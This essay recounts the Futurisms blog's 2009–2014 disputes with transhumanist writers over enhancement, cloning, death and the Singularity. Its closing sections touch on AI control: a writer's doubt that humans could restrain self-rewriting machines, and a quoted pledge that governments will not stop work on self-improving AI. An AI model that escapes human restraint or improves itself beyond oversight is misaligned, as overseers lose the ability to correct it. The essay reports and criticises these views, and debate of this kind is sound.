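# The Futurisms Blog and Its Disputes with Transhumanist Bloggers, 2009–2014

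## The blog, its writers and their opponents

Futurisms was a blog of The New Atlantis, an American journal of essays on science, technology and politics. Charles T. Rubin, Ari N. Schulman and Adam Keiper wrote most of it. They started it in autumn 2009 to criticise transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits. Several transhumanists replied on their own blogs, mainly Michael Anissimov of Accelerating Future and Kyle Munkittrick of Pop Transhumanism.

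The limits transhumanists want to overcome include ordinary intelligence as well as ageing. James Hughes (2007), in *H+ and Religion*, quoted a Wikipedia definition that listed "stupidity, suffering, disease, ageing and involuntary death" as conditions to be rid of. Hughes was a prominent transhumanist, and Futurisms later answered a series of his essays one by one. Enhancement, in this debate, means using technology to raise human capacities above a healthy level, as opposed to curing disease. A posthuman is a being, descended from humans or made by them, whose capacities far exceed any human's.

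Many transhumanists also expected a Singularity, a point at which machines smarter than humans improve themselves and change the world faster than people can foresee. According to the online chronology *Timeline of AI safety*, an article by Vernor Vinge popularised the idea in 1993. The encyclopedia article *Technological singularity* explains that Vinge borrowed the word from physics. Physicists cannot predict what happens at the singularity inside a black hole, and Vinge thought people would similarly be unable to predict what happened once superintelligent machines existed. A Singularitarian expects this event and works to bring about a good version of it.

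Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for the project of building very capable AI that reliably acts for human good. Schulman, writing in The New Atlantis, described it as making sure that such machines "will do what we say without harming us". That is a slightly different aim, since a machine acting for people's good might have to disobey them.

Transhumanists used "bioconservative" for a wide range of critics who opposed the technological remaking of human beings or wanted to restrict it. In a November 2009 comment thread at The New Atlantis, someone who was almost certainly Anissimov asked whether the blog's writers wanted to ban all enhancement or only regulate it carefully, and said he favoured some form of regulation himself. Supporting regulation therefore did not by itself place someone on either side.

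### The opening post

Keiper wrote the opening post on October 3, 2009, or shortly before, since Schulman's first post, published that day, thanks "Adam" for the introduction (The New Atlantis, 2009). Keiper promised "civil skepticism" towards a cluster of movements that share the beliefs that machines will become much more intelligent than people, that technology will radically alter human bodies, that minds will merge with machines, and that molecular nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) will bring about many of these changes.

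Keiper's technical objection was that these futurists' more extreme claims seemed to rest more on wishes than on any rigorous assessment of what is possible. He thought it more important that their aspirations show a misguided understanding of the human person and of political community, one he called "shallow, solipsistic, and utopian".

Keiper placed transhumanism on the periphery of modern science but gave two reasons for taking it seriously. He argued first that its aims connect with those of modern science as a whole, which he traced to Bacon and Descartes. His second reason was that even if most of the movement's predictions fail, a few successes could disrupt human life, and the pursuit itself does harm. The first reason is less precise. *Critiquing the Project to Reengineer Humanity* (2009), published in First Things, a journal of religion and public life, recommended the blog but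 found the phrase about the "central aims" of modern science too general. The second reason supports Keiper's case better, because the moral objection holds even if the technical objection is also correct.

The three writers differed in how far they shared the technical objection. Schulman reported in The New Atlantis in 2011 that Keiper found many of the broad predictions basically implausible, while Rubin and Schulman himself thought a good number were at least theoretically possible. All three agreed that the Singularity is not inevitable and that bringing it about would be a bad choice.

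### The people and their institutions

Rubin taught political science at Duquesne University and was a contributing editor of the journal. He had written about the project of remaking human beings since the journal's early issues, and he was writing a book on the subject when the blog began. Schulman, the journal's assistant editor, had studied computer science at the University of Texas, developed software for a living and founded ClassPoint, a course-planning site. Earlier in 2009 he had published "Why Minds Are Not Like Computers", an essay against treating the mind as a program. Keiper, an editor at the journal, handled much of the direct correspondence with opponents. Guests wrote occasionally, including Mark Gubrud, who worked on technology and international security and contributed *Why Transhumanism Won't Work* (2010).

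In October 2010, *singularitarian rebukes the nerd rapture crowd*, a post on the sceptical technology blog Weird Things, noted that Anissimov was media director of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Yudkowsky had founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, its declared mission until 2006 was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2013. Weird Things cautioned that Anissimov's blog gave his own opinions and not the institute's positions, and the same is true of his side of the dispute with Futurisms.

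In an April 2011 interview for H+ Magazine, Michael Anissimov told the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that human beings are "among the stupidest possible species smart enough to launch a civilization". He argued that people who see human intelligence as a natural peak underestimate what a superintelligence would mean. Commenters quoted from the interview in the LessWrong forum thread *Ben Goertzel interviews Michael Anissimov*. Anissimov was also an established member of the wider movement, and the World Transhumanist Association thanked him by name for comments on its FAQ.

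Munkittrick cared more about rights and reproduction than about superintelligence, and he wrote to amuse. He had a master's degree in bioethics and critical theory from New York University and directed a programme at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a transhumanist advocacy organisation that republished his posts. By early 2011 he was also writing for one of Discover magazine's blogs. The two transhumanist camps disliked each other. In *New Atlantis' Response to Hughes' Problems of Transhumanism* (2010) Munkittrick made a joke about AI "worshipers", and a reader who shared the Singularitarian position commented that he resented it. Another reader, a supporter of the Singularity Institute, remarked that Futurisms treated Hughes much as Hughes treated the institute's supporters.

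### The sequence of exchanges

Some posts in the journal's archive are undated or unsigned, and the archive's dates can differ by a day from those given elsewhere. The New Atlantis' *Selected Futurisms Posts* (2024) gives December 30, 2009 for a post that the archive entry for *An Ideal Model for WBE* (2009) puts on December 31. Cross-references between posts supply most of the missing information.

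- By October 3, 2009, Keiper had opened the blog and Schulman had followed with his first post.
- On November 29, 2009, The New Atlantis answered a post in which Anissimov had put the critics' objections down to religion. The reply is unsigned, but its author speaks of Rubin in the third person, which leaves Keiper or Schulman.
- Between that reply and April 2010, to judge by the numbering of posts, Anissimov published a criticism of transhumanist thinking and credited Futurisms, and an essay of Rubin's, with prompting it. The New Atlantis welcomed this in a short unsigned post.
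- On April 9, 2010, Munkittrick challenged the blog over Rubin's latest reply to Hughes.
- Later in April 2010 Keiper published *The Life of the Clone (and the Narcissism of the Cloner)*. Munkittrick answered on April 23, Schulman replied to him on May 1 and Keiper in the days after, and Munkittrick responded to both on May 18. An unsigned Futurisms post then closed the exchange.
- In spring 2011 Schulman wrote two posts about Anissimov, the first prompted by malware on his server and the second on what Schulman regarded as sham caution among transhumanists. Neither copy has a date, but in the archive's running order an item on that year's Time 100 list falls between them, and a comment under the first mentions the recent nuclear accident in Japan.
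- Later in 2011 Schulman wrote a third post, on Anissimov's deletion of a jibe at Futurisms. The same year the journal published two essays on Friendly AI, one by Rubin and one by Keiper and Schulman.
- On March 18, 2014 came "Beware Responsible Discourse", the latest post in the journal's selected list. The blog outlived it: *Using Cloning for Human Enhancement* looks back on the cloning exchange as five years old, which puts that post in about 2015.

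### How the two sides argued

The April 2010 dispute began with an essay by Hughes on liberal democracy and rule by experts. Rubin replied that transhumanists were drawn to the idea of an enlightened machine despot. Munkittrick objected in a comment that Hughes had rejected despotism in the same essay. Keiper answered that Rubin was responding to the last paragraph, where Hughes wrote that if he could convince himself that despotism was the only way forward, "I also would be tempted". Munkittrick moved the argument to his own blog, Keiper emailed him, and Munkittrick published part of the email in his comment thread. The essay supports Munkittrick's reading. Hughes did not convince himself that despotism was the only way forward, so his statement does not commit him to supporting it. It does show what would tempt him, but that is a weaker charge than saying he wants a despot.

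Munkittrick respected Futurisms and called it "refreshing", but he had a larger complaint. Its writers, he wrote, never disclosed their own values, so a reader learned "merely what they stand against". He asked whether they opposed cognitive enhancement and, if so, why. Keiper replied that the blog existed to monitor and criticise, and that its writers were closer to "food critics who want to help you find a better restaurant" than to chefs. That is a fair defence of the technical objection in the opening post, since one can show that a forecast is weak without offering another, but a poor defence of the moral objection. Calling an understanding of the human person shallow relies on a deeper one, and Munkittrick was entitled to ask what it was. Keiper said that readers could find a fuller sense of it in the journal's archives.

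The exchange over cloning was more substantive. The economist Bryan Caplan had announced that he wanted to clone himself and raise the baby as his son. Keiper answered with passages from the US President's Council on Bioethics, which worried that a cloned child would grow up under a "precedent life", that of the person copied, and that this would limit the child's sense of independence. In *A Clone of My Own* (2010), Munkittrick replied that identical twins share a womb, a birthday, a household and a generation and still become different people, while a cloned child would share far less with the original. He added that critics who warn of stigma against cloned children help to create it.

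The council had already considered twins, arguing that neither has lived first, so neither knows in advance how the other's life turns out. Munkittrick quoted that passage, but his list of shared circumstances is about how alike two people are and mostly leaves out who comes first. His best answer is that all children live in the shadow of a parent or relative. Neither side had the evidence to settle whether a genetic copy would feel that shadow more heavily.

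Schulman objected that defenders of enhancement first describe some novel good and then answer criticism by claiming that the enhancement "won't be very different from anything we already have". Munkittrick replied in *A Clone of My Own continued* (2010) that a technology can be new in quality without raising new ethical questions. A contraceptive better than all existing ones, for example, would be a novel good, but it would raise no moral question that condoms had not already raised. This distinction is sound, but it does not show that cloning is such a case.

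The two sides seemed to agree on safety, but Munkittrick conceded more than he noticed. He held that the risks of cloning must fall to the level of an ordinary pregnancy before anyone even considers human experiments. Keiper, writing in The New Atlantis, cited the council's argument that success with animals could never show this, because the step from animals to humans carries risks of unknown size and the first child conceived would bear them. Munkittrick replied that he did not disagree. But if the council is right, nobody can show that cloning meets his standard without first running the human experiments it forbids, and his conclusion that cloning should be legal "once safe" may never apply.

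The two sides sometimes made more progress in comment threads than in posts. Under the November 2009 reply to Anissimov, Yudkowsky challenged his opponents to name one bioconservative paper that engaged with "advanced" transhumanist writers, among whom he counted himself. The blog's writer pointed to several pieces by Rubin, and the next commenter, evidently Yudkowsky, granted that one of them "seems reasonably engaged". In the same thread, Anissimov conceded that his post was not a refutation and offered to read more.

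### What survives

Futurisms remains on the journal's website, but the comments no longer show names, so readers have to work out from the replies who wrote them. Munkittrick's main posts survive in full because the IEET republished them. Much less survives of Anissimov's side, mainly the passages that Futurisms quoted from his posts against it and a few comments he left under its articles. The New Atlantis published a copy of a post he deleted in 2011 and told readers to check it against Yahoo's cache before the cache updated.

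Comparing Munkittrick's original posts with what Futurisms wrote about them helps show how far to trust its accounts of other writers. The quotations are reliable. When Keiper quoted Munkittrick's passage on stigma, he kept the wording except for replacing "bioconservatives" with "opponents of cloning". The paraphrases are less reliable. According to the unsigned closing post in The New Atlantis, Munkittrick refused to concede that cloning might have "any effect whatsoever on the cloned child", but he had written on May 18 that cloning changes the relationship between parents and children "in lots of ways", none of them unique to cloning. Futurisms therefore probably quoted Anissimov accurately too, but its summaries of his views and its choice of which sentences to quote deserve more caution.

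## Should humanity be improved or superseded?

Rubin had been attacking the idea of a posthuman future for six years before Futurisms began, and the blog's arguments mostly start from his essays. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, in the first issue of The New Atlantis in spring 2003, he criticized a small group of writers he called "extinctionists". They included the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and Gregory Paul and Earl Cox, who co-wrote *Beyond Humanity*. As Rubin read them, they expected intelligent machines to replace human beings and welcomed this.

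### Rubin's case against extinction

Rubin retold their story like this. The brain is a machine that obeys the laws of physics, so engineers can eventually copy what it does. Once a computer responds as a person would, we have the same evidence that it is conscious as we have that our neighbours are. Brain scanning will then let people move their minds into hardware, and anyone who stays behind will lose an evolutionary competition with the machines. A few humans may survive in something like a zoo.

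He declined to argue about feasibility, because betting that something is impossible assumes that we know the limits of human ingenuity. Instead, he asked whether the outcome is unavoidable and whether it is good.

Rubin found two arguments that humanity's replacement is unavoidable: that evolution demands it, and that someone else will do it if we do not. He thought both were weak. Evolutionary theory gives no species a duty to help replace itself, and Samuel Butler had imagined a people who respond differently, destroying most of their machines, in his novel *Erewhon*. In a later book chapter, *What is the Good of Transhumanism?* (2008), Rubin added that rivalry makes restraint difficult but not impossible. Kurzweil had co-written an editorial in 2005 against publishing the genome of the 1918 flu virus, even though "someone else will do it" applies there too.

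The argument about whether the outcome is good depends on personal identity. Moravec held that a person is a pattern, so a machine running that pattern would be the same person. Rubin replied that the body matters more than this allows, since people at 45 have different longings and duties from those they had at 16, partly because their bodies have aged. A mind that thinks far faster and forgets nothing would resemble its human original about as much as an adult resembles the baby he once was. Rubin concluded that we cannot judge whether such a being's life would be better than ours, just as a lemur could not have imagined a good human life and would panic in our world. Moravec conceded part of this, writing that in the long run "each of us will be a completely changed being".

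These analogies prove less than Rubin wanted. Nobody thinks that growing up kills the baby, and the lemur's panic does not show that its descendants are worse off. The argument does show that nobody can recommend the posthuman world by listing human pleasures it would supply, as Kurzweil did with virtual sex. But by the same reasoning, Rubin cannot call that world worse. For much of the essay he claims only that its superiority is "an open question", and his closing verdict, "a dangerous delusion", is stronger than his reasons support.

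The philosopher John Messerly, an affiliate scholar of the IEET, discussed the essay in *Summary of Charles T. Rubin's, "Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature"* (2016). He called it a "systematic attack" on Kurzweil and Moravec, noted that it avoids the question of feasibility, and otherwise barely judged it. He reduced its message to rejecting transhumanist ideals and accepting our finitude. One reader of the summary called Rubin "Panglossian", arguing that it is easy to praise the human condition from a comfortable life in a rich country. The complaint is fair to the summary, which leaves out Rubin's call for "truly human, rather than post-human, progress" against real hardship, but less fair to the essay.

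In *The Rhetoric of Extinction* (2006), Rubin reviewed four books on nearer-term enhancements, by Ramez Naam, James Hughes, the journalist Joel Garreau and Michael Chorost, a deaf writer who considered himself a cyborg because he had a cochlear implant. All four books rely heavily on stories of illness or disability. Naam, for example, moves from computer-assisted sight for the blind to letting healthy people see parts of the spectrum that are now invisible. Rubin objected that helping the disabled presupposes a norm of health, and that if this norm justifies using a technology, it might also justify refusing uses that go beyond it. Chorost was happy that his hearing was closer to normal than it had ever been, and did not complain that he could not hear what dogs hear.

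This works only if the norm is an upper limit. Someone can consistently believe that deafness is bad, ordinary hearing is good and sharper hearing would be better. The philosopher John Harris recognised no such limit in *Enhancing Evolution*. Rubin (2008), reviewing the book, summarised his view as being that we are already enhanced and that enhancing ourselves is simply what human beings do.

The 2006 essay ends with the charge that the party of post-humanity "gives up on mankind, which it barely understands". The astronomer Milan Ćirković called this "Rubin's fallacy" in *The penalty of Adams* (2026). He argued that new forms of life do not require the extinction of old ones, since bacteria still flourish some two billion years after complex cells evolved. He added that most living transhumanists do not want humanity to end, and asked who is entitled to say that they understand humanity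 less than anyone else does.

His last question is a good one, since Rubin was generalising from four books. The biological point is weaker. It shows that extinction need not follow, but Rubin was worried about what powerful beings do to weaker ones, and in the 2008 chapter he pointed to how humans have treated animals. Unlike Rubin, Ćirković does not count it as disappearance if humans turn into beings who keep human values and add to them. Their disagreement is over whether those values would survive the change.

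### The quarrel over religion

Anissimov's first post against the blog survives only through the reply, *Looking for Serious Debate* (November 2009). According to the reply, Anissimov quoted an article claiming that all prominent opponents of transhumanism, including Francis Fukuyama, Leon Kass and Bill McKibben, are religious. He added that such critics want immortality as he does but expect to get it "through magic". The post did not address whether humanity should be improved or superseded.

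The blog's writer answered in The New Atlantis that calling an argument religious does not refute it. He said that Fukuyama, Kass and McKibben make arguments anyone can assess without sharing a faith, and that nobody at Futurisms had ever defended suffering as a way into paradise. In the comments, Anissimov fell back on the more careful claim that a person's religious position influences what he finds significant, even when he never mentions it. That is plausible, and it might explain why someone accepts a bad argument, but Anissimov would still have had to show that the argument was bad. Nobody in the thread answered his question about banning or regulating enhancement.

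Yudkowsky's challenge in the same thread was more productive. He named himself, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Max More, and the economist Robin Hanson as examples of "advanced" transhumanists. He excluded Kurzweil, one of Rubin's main targets in 2003. The blog's writer refused to ignore Kurzweil, who outsold the others and had featured prominently at the latest Singularity Summit, but he also listed work by Rubin on More and Bostrom. He said that Bostrom had declined an invitation to answer Rubin's response to him in a 2008 volume from the President's Council on Bioethics. Yudkowsky evidently accepted the chapter *What is the Good of Transhumanism?* as "reasonably engaged".

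Rubin worked mainly from two public documents, Bostrom's *Transhumanist FAQ* and More's *Principles of Extropy*. He also used David Pearce's proposal to engineer universal happiness and a paper by Bostrom, but cited neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky. He defended his choice of sources by arguing that a movement that recruits through such documents should answer for them.

### Is there a standard of improvement?

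In that chapter Rubin argued that transhumanists promise health, happiness and long life while rejecting nature, tradition and religion as guides to what those words mean. For Pearce, for instance, happiness is a brain state that engineers could produce whatever the person was doing. Rubin found that transhumanists offered free choice and diversity in place of an account of a good life.

Rubin doubted that parents would remain free to choose whether to enhance their children. Bostrom wanted to leave genetic decisions to parents but would let the law stop a modification that would "drastically curtail" a child's options. Rubin argued that once enhancements are common and widen everyone else's options, refusing them will look like the same kind of harm. This is his best argument because it starts from Bostrom's own rule and only has to extend it from harming a child to neglecting one.

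Bostrom also suggested that what we value in ourselves is being humane, meaning qualities such as compassion, humour, curiosity and the wish to be better. Rubin replied that these qualities are good because of the kind of beings we are, and that compassion, for example, matters among separate creatures who can suffer. Bostrom wrote of exploring "hitherto inaccessible realms of value", and Rubin concluded that pursuing a good nobody can yet describe is an act of faith.

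This is probably the essay that Anissimov later credited with showing him a problem in transhumanist thinking. His post is lost, and the notice of it in The New Atlantis doesn't identify the essay or the problem. But the blog had pointed him to the chapter in November, and a reader who had just read "Rubin's paper" took it as a critique of transhumanism as a mass movement. The reader answered that humans and posthumans need no "single common standard", and that reply fits the 2008 chapter better than the earlier essays. The only detail quoted in the notice is Anissimov's complaint that it is "unacceptable" for rifle bullets to do the body severe damage.

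Munkittrick argued the question of a standard more directly. Rubin had posted a photograph of Audrey Hepburn to see whether it would start a debate about what makes a human being good. Munkittrick responded with four points, which survive in Rubin's account in The New Atlantis.

Munkittrick first argued that ideas of goodness change over time. Rubin agreed, but thought this trivial unless one assumes that all such ideas are only products of their period. Munkittrick then said that these ideas have centred on intelligent, rational adults and that transhumanism merely extends them. Rubin called this a simplified history, though a fair description of transhumanism. Munkittrick also accused the blog of privileging a late-twentieth-century humanism. Rubin said he admired much of that humanism, and that both its adherents and transhumanists could learn a great deal from Thomas More, Montaigne and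 Plato.

Munkittrick also asked whether Hepburn was good because she was beautiful, or kind, or a great actress. He asked whether her smoking was good, and whether preventing her miscarriages would have lessened her. Even if everyone agreed that her fashion sense made her good, he argued, someone would propose Coco Chanel as better. Rubin suspected that Munkittrick asked these questions to suggest that they have no rational answers.

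Some enhancements do not require a theory of what makes a person good. A doctor able to prevent a miscarriage needs to know only that the woman wants the pregnancy. Parents choosing a child's traits, however, have to rank kindness against looks or talent, especially if more of one means less of another. Munkittrick's comparison with Chanel assumes that people can judge better and worse within a single quality. Weighing different qualities against each other is harder, but this does not show that every weighing is equally good. Rubin did not attempt such a weighing either. He said he would enjoy the debate but never said what made Hepburn good. He had come closest in the 2003 essay, where he named love, excellence, courage and charity and held that they cannot be separated from human finitude.

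Several transhumanists do have a standard. Pearce's is happiness and Bostrom's, in the *FAQ*, is humaneness. A later critic, Levin (2024), in *Transhumanism Is Dangerously Unradical*, found another in the work of Harris and Julian Savulescu, which is that people should raise chosen capacities as far as technology permits and that doing less would be "irrational". These standards can conflict, since a being of enormous capacity might be neither happy nor humane. Rubin was therefore right that "better" has no agreed meaning in the movement, but disagreeing about a standard does not make transhumanists nihilists, as he charged. Some insiders admitted the lack of agreement. Jackson (2008), writing as a transhumanist in the Journal of Evolution and Technology, called a theory of intrinsic value "an urgent task" and criticised libertarian allies who treat personal preference as beyond question.

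Rubin's stronger argument is that any such standard comes from human beings, and that sufficiently radical enhancement would produce beings who need not share it. Bostrom answered that many enhancements are modest and that people can explore the posthuman in small steps, learning what is worth valuing as they go. This seems right for the early steps, but by the later ones, those judging may no longer hold the values the process began with. Rubin's case is therefore strong against deliberately superseding humanity but much weaker against improving it.

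### Free choice

Many transhumanists would let each individual set the standard, a position Schulman addressed in *The Myth of Libertarian Enhancement, Cont'd* (November 9, 2009). He argued that other people's choices can restrict freedom, as governments do. When many baseball players take drugs, or many students take Ritalin to study, the others come under pressure to do the same. Each decision makes sense for the person making it, but together these decisions can leave everyone worse off.

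A reader objected that being pressured is not the same as being forced, since people do live without mobile phones. Keiper responded with the example of the Amish, whom transhumanists liked to cite as proof that anyone can opt out. He wrote that the Amish reached their way of life through a series of "wrenching schisms", and that people who refused enhancement would likewise lose ordinary contact with most of humanity.

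Schulman's own example of phones limits what he can claim. Useful inventions often put pressure on people who would rather do without them, and few would restrict phones for that reason. He did show that enhancement is a matter for public debate, which was his stated aim. His argument is also weaker for some enhancements than for others. A commenter called Kurt9 said that he had no interest in study drugs and wanted to live for thousands of years, and nobody answered him before the comments closed. A drug that helps in competitive exams loses its advantage when everyone takes it, but extra years of life would still benefit people if everyone had them.

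In *On Lizardman and Liberalism*, Keiper argued against the transhumanist Anders Sandberg, who had welcomed the spread of tolerance as a victory over peer pressure and social prejudice. Keiper replied that tolerance is itself a shared value, which people must teach and practise, so a freedom that rejects all norms destroys the tolerance it depends on. This warning is sound, though a person can reject many norms and still teach tolerance.

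Other defenders of enhancement treated the choice as already made. Ronald Bailey wrote that "enhancements are going to happen" in *The Case for Enhancing People*, which The New Atlantis itself published. When a New York Times writer called enhancements hard to resist, Futurisms replied that staying in bed that morning had also been hard to resist, in a post excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society.

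### Death

Three days after Schulman's post, according to the list in The New Atlantis, the blog published "The problem with defending death". Death is the hardest subject for the critics, and Rubin himself called the effort to defeat it "at least understandable" in 2008. In a later post in The New Atlantis about the transhumanist novelist Zoltan Istvan, the blog's writer cited Epicurus's teaching that "death is nothing to us". A reader replied that he liked being human but would prefer not to be dead. Epicurus's argument against fearing death does not show that people should refuse a longer life.

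Rubin had a better argument in *Humanity Does Not Strike Back* (2023), a review of a book by the critic Adam Kirsch. He wrote that mortality arguably helps give a life meaning because each person is a link in a chain of generations. Rubin used this as an argument against ending the species, and it is a strong one. It counts against much longer lives only if the long-lived stop having children or leave no room for them.

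### Progress

Critics sometimes called the blog's writers Luddites or enemies of progress. A 2014 post in The New Atlantis responded with a passage from Rubin's new book, *Eclipse of Man*. Rubin praised the modern outlook that treats poverty and disease as problems to solve and has let more people live longer, wealthier and healthier lives, but he objected to moving from improving human life to replacing it. He suggested that if wanting to help people flourish is philanthropic, wanting a future without them is misanthropic. He thought intelligence, pleasure and power are good within a human life but can become "meaningless, perverse, or destructive" outside it.

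Reviewers disagreed about Rubin's book. The reviewer for the Claremont Review of Books illustrated Rubin's worry by imagining birds persuaded to become airplanes and asking what would remain of the birds. The reviewer for Issues in Science and Technology thought Rubin built his case "in a peculiarly haphazard way".

The passage answers the charge of opposing progress, but Rubin still has to say where improvement stops. The post on Istvan shows how difficult that is. Its author urged gratitude for human nature instead of resentment. In a comment that is evidently his, he granted that we would be better off if our bodies could make vitamin C, as most mammals' bodies do, but advised people to drink orange juice rather than attempt a dangerous and costly genetic repair. This concedes that the repair would be acceptable in principle, because the only remaining objections are danger and cost, and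 both could shrink.

Ćirković wrote in 2026 that the days of bioconservative opposition in the style of Kass and Fukuyama are "mostly over", and that the new hostility to transhumanism comes from a different worldview. His evidence is two recent books, one by Kirsch and one by the science journalist Adam Becker. Kirsch fits the description, since he criticises Kass and, as Rubin complained, would rather not be associated with bioconservatives. But two books can show only that new opponents have appeared, and Ćirković added that the older opposition arguably still slows some technologies, including gene editing.

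## The Singularity and the charge of false caution

Schulman thought much of what transhumanists predicted might be possible, so he cared how they handled the dangers. In 2011 he accused the most safety-minded among them of only appearing careful. His main target was Anissimov, whom readers knew for warning about what could go wrong with AI.

### The infected server

In spring 2011 malware infected the server that hosted Accelerating Future. Anissimov told readers he was backing everything up and reinstalling, and Google's browser warned people away from the site. Schulman mocked this in The New Atlantis, along with errors in H+ Magazine's news feed and computer trouble that had delayed talks at a transhumanist conference the previous summer. He wrote that Apple's products had recently failed at an Apple event too, but that Steve Jobs was only suggesting that people buy his computers, "not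 that we literally live in them".

Anissimov replied in the comments that he always stressed that technology fails. He added that only transhumanism "calls attention to the riskiest technologies", those whose failure could mean human extinction. Another reader said that the infection wasn't ironic, because it illustrated what Anissimov worried about. This is a good answer to the joke, since the failure of Anissimov's own software doesn't refute his warning that software fails. A third reader disputed the word "only", pointing out that engineers draw attention to possible failures all the time.

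Schulman answered Anissimov in a second post in The New Atlantis, "The Disinformation Campaign of Transhumanist 'Caution'". He accepted that transhumanists call attention to these risks, but said they are also the people promoting the technologies.

### Why Schulman thought the caution was false

Schulman named Anissimov, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt as writers who present themselves as the responsible wing of transhumanism. He argued that their warnings do nothing to reduce the movement's enthusiasm, and that Anissimov never considered that "the whole project might be ill-begotten". Schulman thought this was because Anissimov believed too readily in the promise of the technologies.

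Schulman then argued that when a critic calls the project reckless, other transhumanists can reply that serious people are already working on the risks and return to their hopes with a clear conscience. He concluded that the cautious writers "function as a sort of disinformation campaign", whatever they intend. To show this, he would have had to find people who would have slowed down or stopped without this reassurance, and he named none. Most of his evidence is instead about the quality of the caution.

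His clearest example came from Rothblatt, who had asked how anyone could ethically create a machine mind, given that the mind cannot consent to its own creation. She answered that someone else could consent for it, as parents implicitly do for a child, and that an ethics committee could take on this role. She also predicted that copies of people's minds would be "so enticing that any ethical dilemma will find a resolution". But demand for a product does not show that making it is right, and if demand is expected to settle the matter, an ethical inquiry is unlikely to end in a refusal.

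The charge of false caution was harder to make against Anissimov. In a post called "Security is Paramount", he wrote that Hitler and Stalin were "amateurs" compared with the new kinds of intelligence that technology would make possible. He also criticised fellow transhumanists who treat nanotechnology, life extension and AI as "a form of candy". Schulman replied that Anissimov was one of them, and cited a post on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate.

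Anissimov had at first supported deliberately warming the planet for the possible benefits. He soon deleted the post, citing uncertainty about the costs and the danger that warming would release methane from clathrates, icy deposits that trap the gas. Schulman had already discussed the episode in "Transhuman Ambitions and the Lesson of Global Warming", which The New Atlantis dates to February 16, 2010. He argued there that people can easily alter complex systems they did not design, but cannot easily predict or control them. Schulman wrote that Anissimov, by naming only one way the plan could fail, implied that it would be acceptable once someone had dealt with the methane.

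Anissimov defended himself by citing Yudkowsky's advice to let evidence blow you about like a leaf. Changing one's mind when a danger comes to light is better than ignoring it, but Yudkowsky's list of virtues also includes humility, which he explained as preparing for the deepest errors in one's own plans. By that standard, Anissimov should have looked for dangers before he approved of the idea. His withdrawn post is fair evidence of haste, though it is one post and nobody had acted on it.

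### The deleted jibe

Anissimov's server was still infected when he wrote about it again. He admitted that he didn't "know jack about viruses" and joked that The New Atlantis would next use this as evidence that a Singularity would never happen, then added that the magazine already had. According to Schulman, Anissimov then edited the post several times without saying so, removing a reader's comment defending the blog's approach, then the joke, and finally the whole post.

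Schulman published the original text and replied in The New Atlantis that he had never used the malware as evidence against a Singularity. His two earlier posts support this. He called the deletions "silent censorship" and pointed out that reversing a change to the atmosphere or the human body is harder than deleting something from a blog. He also thought that someone trying to make his name in AI safety ought to know about computer security, because any AI designed to do harm would descend from viruses. This is a reasonable criticism of Anissimov's expertise, but Schulman's wider claim, that nobody can guarantee how complex software will behave, does not depend on what Anissimov knew.

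### Would anything short of stopping have been enough?

The only reader to comment on the "disinformation" post asked whether the alternative was to not think about the ethical issues at all. The reader argued that the technology would arrive regardless, and that imperfect rules were more likely to produce a good outcome than no rules. This is correct if the technology is coming either way. But Schulman had complained that talk of responsible management makes people more willing to go ahead. If he was right, poor rules could be worse than none, because they might lead people to build technology they otherwise would not have.

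The problem with Schulman's argument is that it fits almost any evidence. He can call transhumanists reckless for ignoring the risks, or say they are easing consciences when they study the risks. Even a writer who seriously considered abandoning the project and then decided to continue would reassure other transhumanists, perhaps more effectively than Anissimov did.

His comments elsewhere suggest a standard of caution that someone could meet without stopping. Under the 2010 post, a reader called Will warned that people notice disasters more readily than the benefits lost to excessive caution. Schulman answered that medicine had roughly the right balance, since most doctors know how little they understand the body and are slow to intervene. In the same thread, Keiper recommended change that is "incremental and respectful of what has come before". A cautious transhumanist could have satisfied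 them both by taking small steps and waiting for the results. Bostrom proposed something close to this for exploring posthuman life, but it is hard to apply to a Singularity, which by definition changes the world faster than people can foresee.

### Aaron Saenz and optimism without control

Futurisms followed the "disinformation" post with a reply to Aaron Saenz, the main writer at the technology site Singularity Hub. Saenz doubted that anyone could keep advanced AI friendly. He pointed out that people already build military drones, which break Isaac Asimov's fictional laws against robots harming humans. He also did not believe human intelligence could restrain a machine that could rewrite its own program. The blog's writer found these arguments powerful and asked in The New Atlantis why Saenz wasn't blogging for Futurisms.

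Saenz remained an optimist. Humanity had not wiped itself out yet, he wrote, and if machine intelligence turned out to be a new Armageddon, "I think we'll be wise enough to walk away." The blog's writer called this a "magic wand" and replied that intelligence is also what lets people do horrible things. Saenz's position also assumes that people will have a chance to walk away, but they may never have one if nobody can control such machines.

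The blog's writer presented Saenz as another example of false caution, but Saenz fits Schulman's theory badly. Schulman held that enthusiasts stay calm because cautious colleagues are working on the dangers. Saenz stayed calm even though he thought those colleagues would fail.

### Charles Stross and the governments

In June 2011 the novelist Charles Stross, well known for fiction about the Singularity, published an essay saying that he thought it unlikely, though he could not prove it impossible. CodeProject's *Three arguments against the singularity* reproduces the text. Stross argued that human intelligence grew out of human bodies and the need to survive, and that people who pay for machines want useful work from them, without laziness, moods or independent motives. He expected machines with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain".

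Stross wrote only a few lines about regulation. He asked whether shutting down a conscious program would be murder, and suggested that society might restrict destructive research on "borderline autonomous intelligences", much as it restricts research on human embryos. His reasons were to protect the programs and to avoid setting a precedent for the inhumane use of people, not to prevent a dangerous superintelligence.

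Anissimov's answer survives mainly in passages that other blogs quoted. According to the science fiction site Futurismic's *Singularity beef, day 2* (2011), he described Stross as one of the only non-religious thinkers to believe human-level AI impossible, although Stross had called it unlikely. In the lines that Futurisms seized on, he declared, "Governments are not going to stop us," and added that if one country shut the work down, it would move to another. He said his side would do "whatever it takes, within reason" to bring about a good Singularity, and that it wanted AIs that try to raise themselves to a higher level, whether or not Stross wanted them.

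The New Atlantis' *revolution within reason* compared the Singularity to Marx's communism. The blog's writer argued that in both cases people do not know what the goal will look like but feel certain that they must reach it. What counts as "within reason" then depends on how necessary the goal seems, and soon comes to mean "by any means necessary". The writer called this "the logic of crusading totalitarianism".

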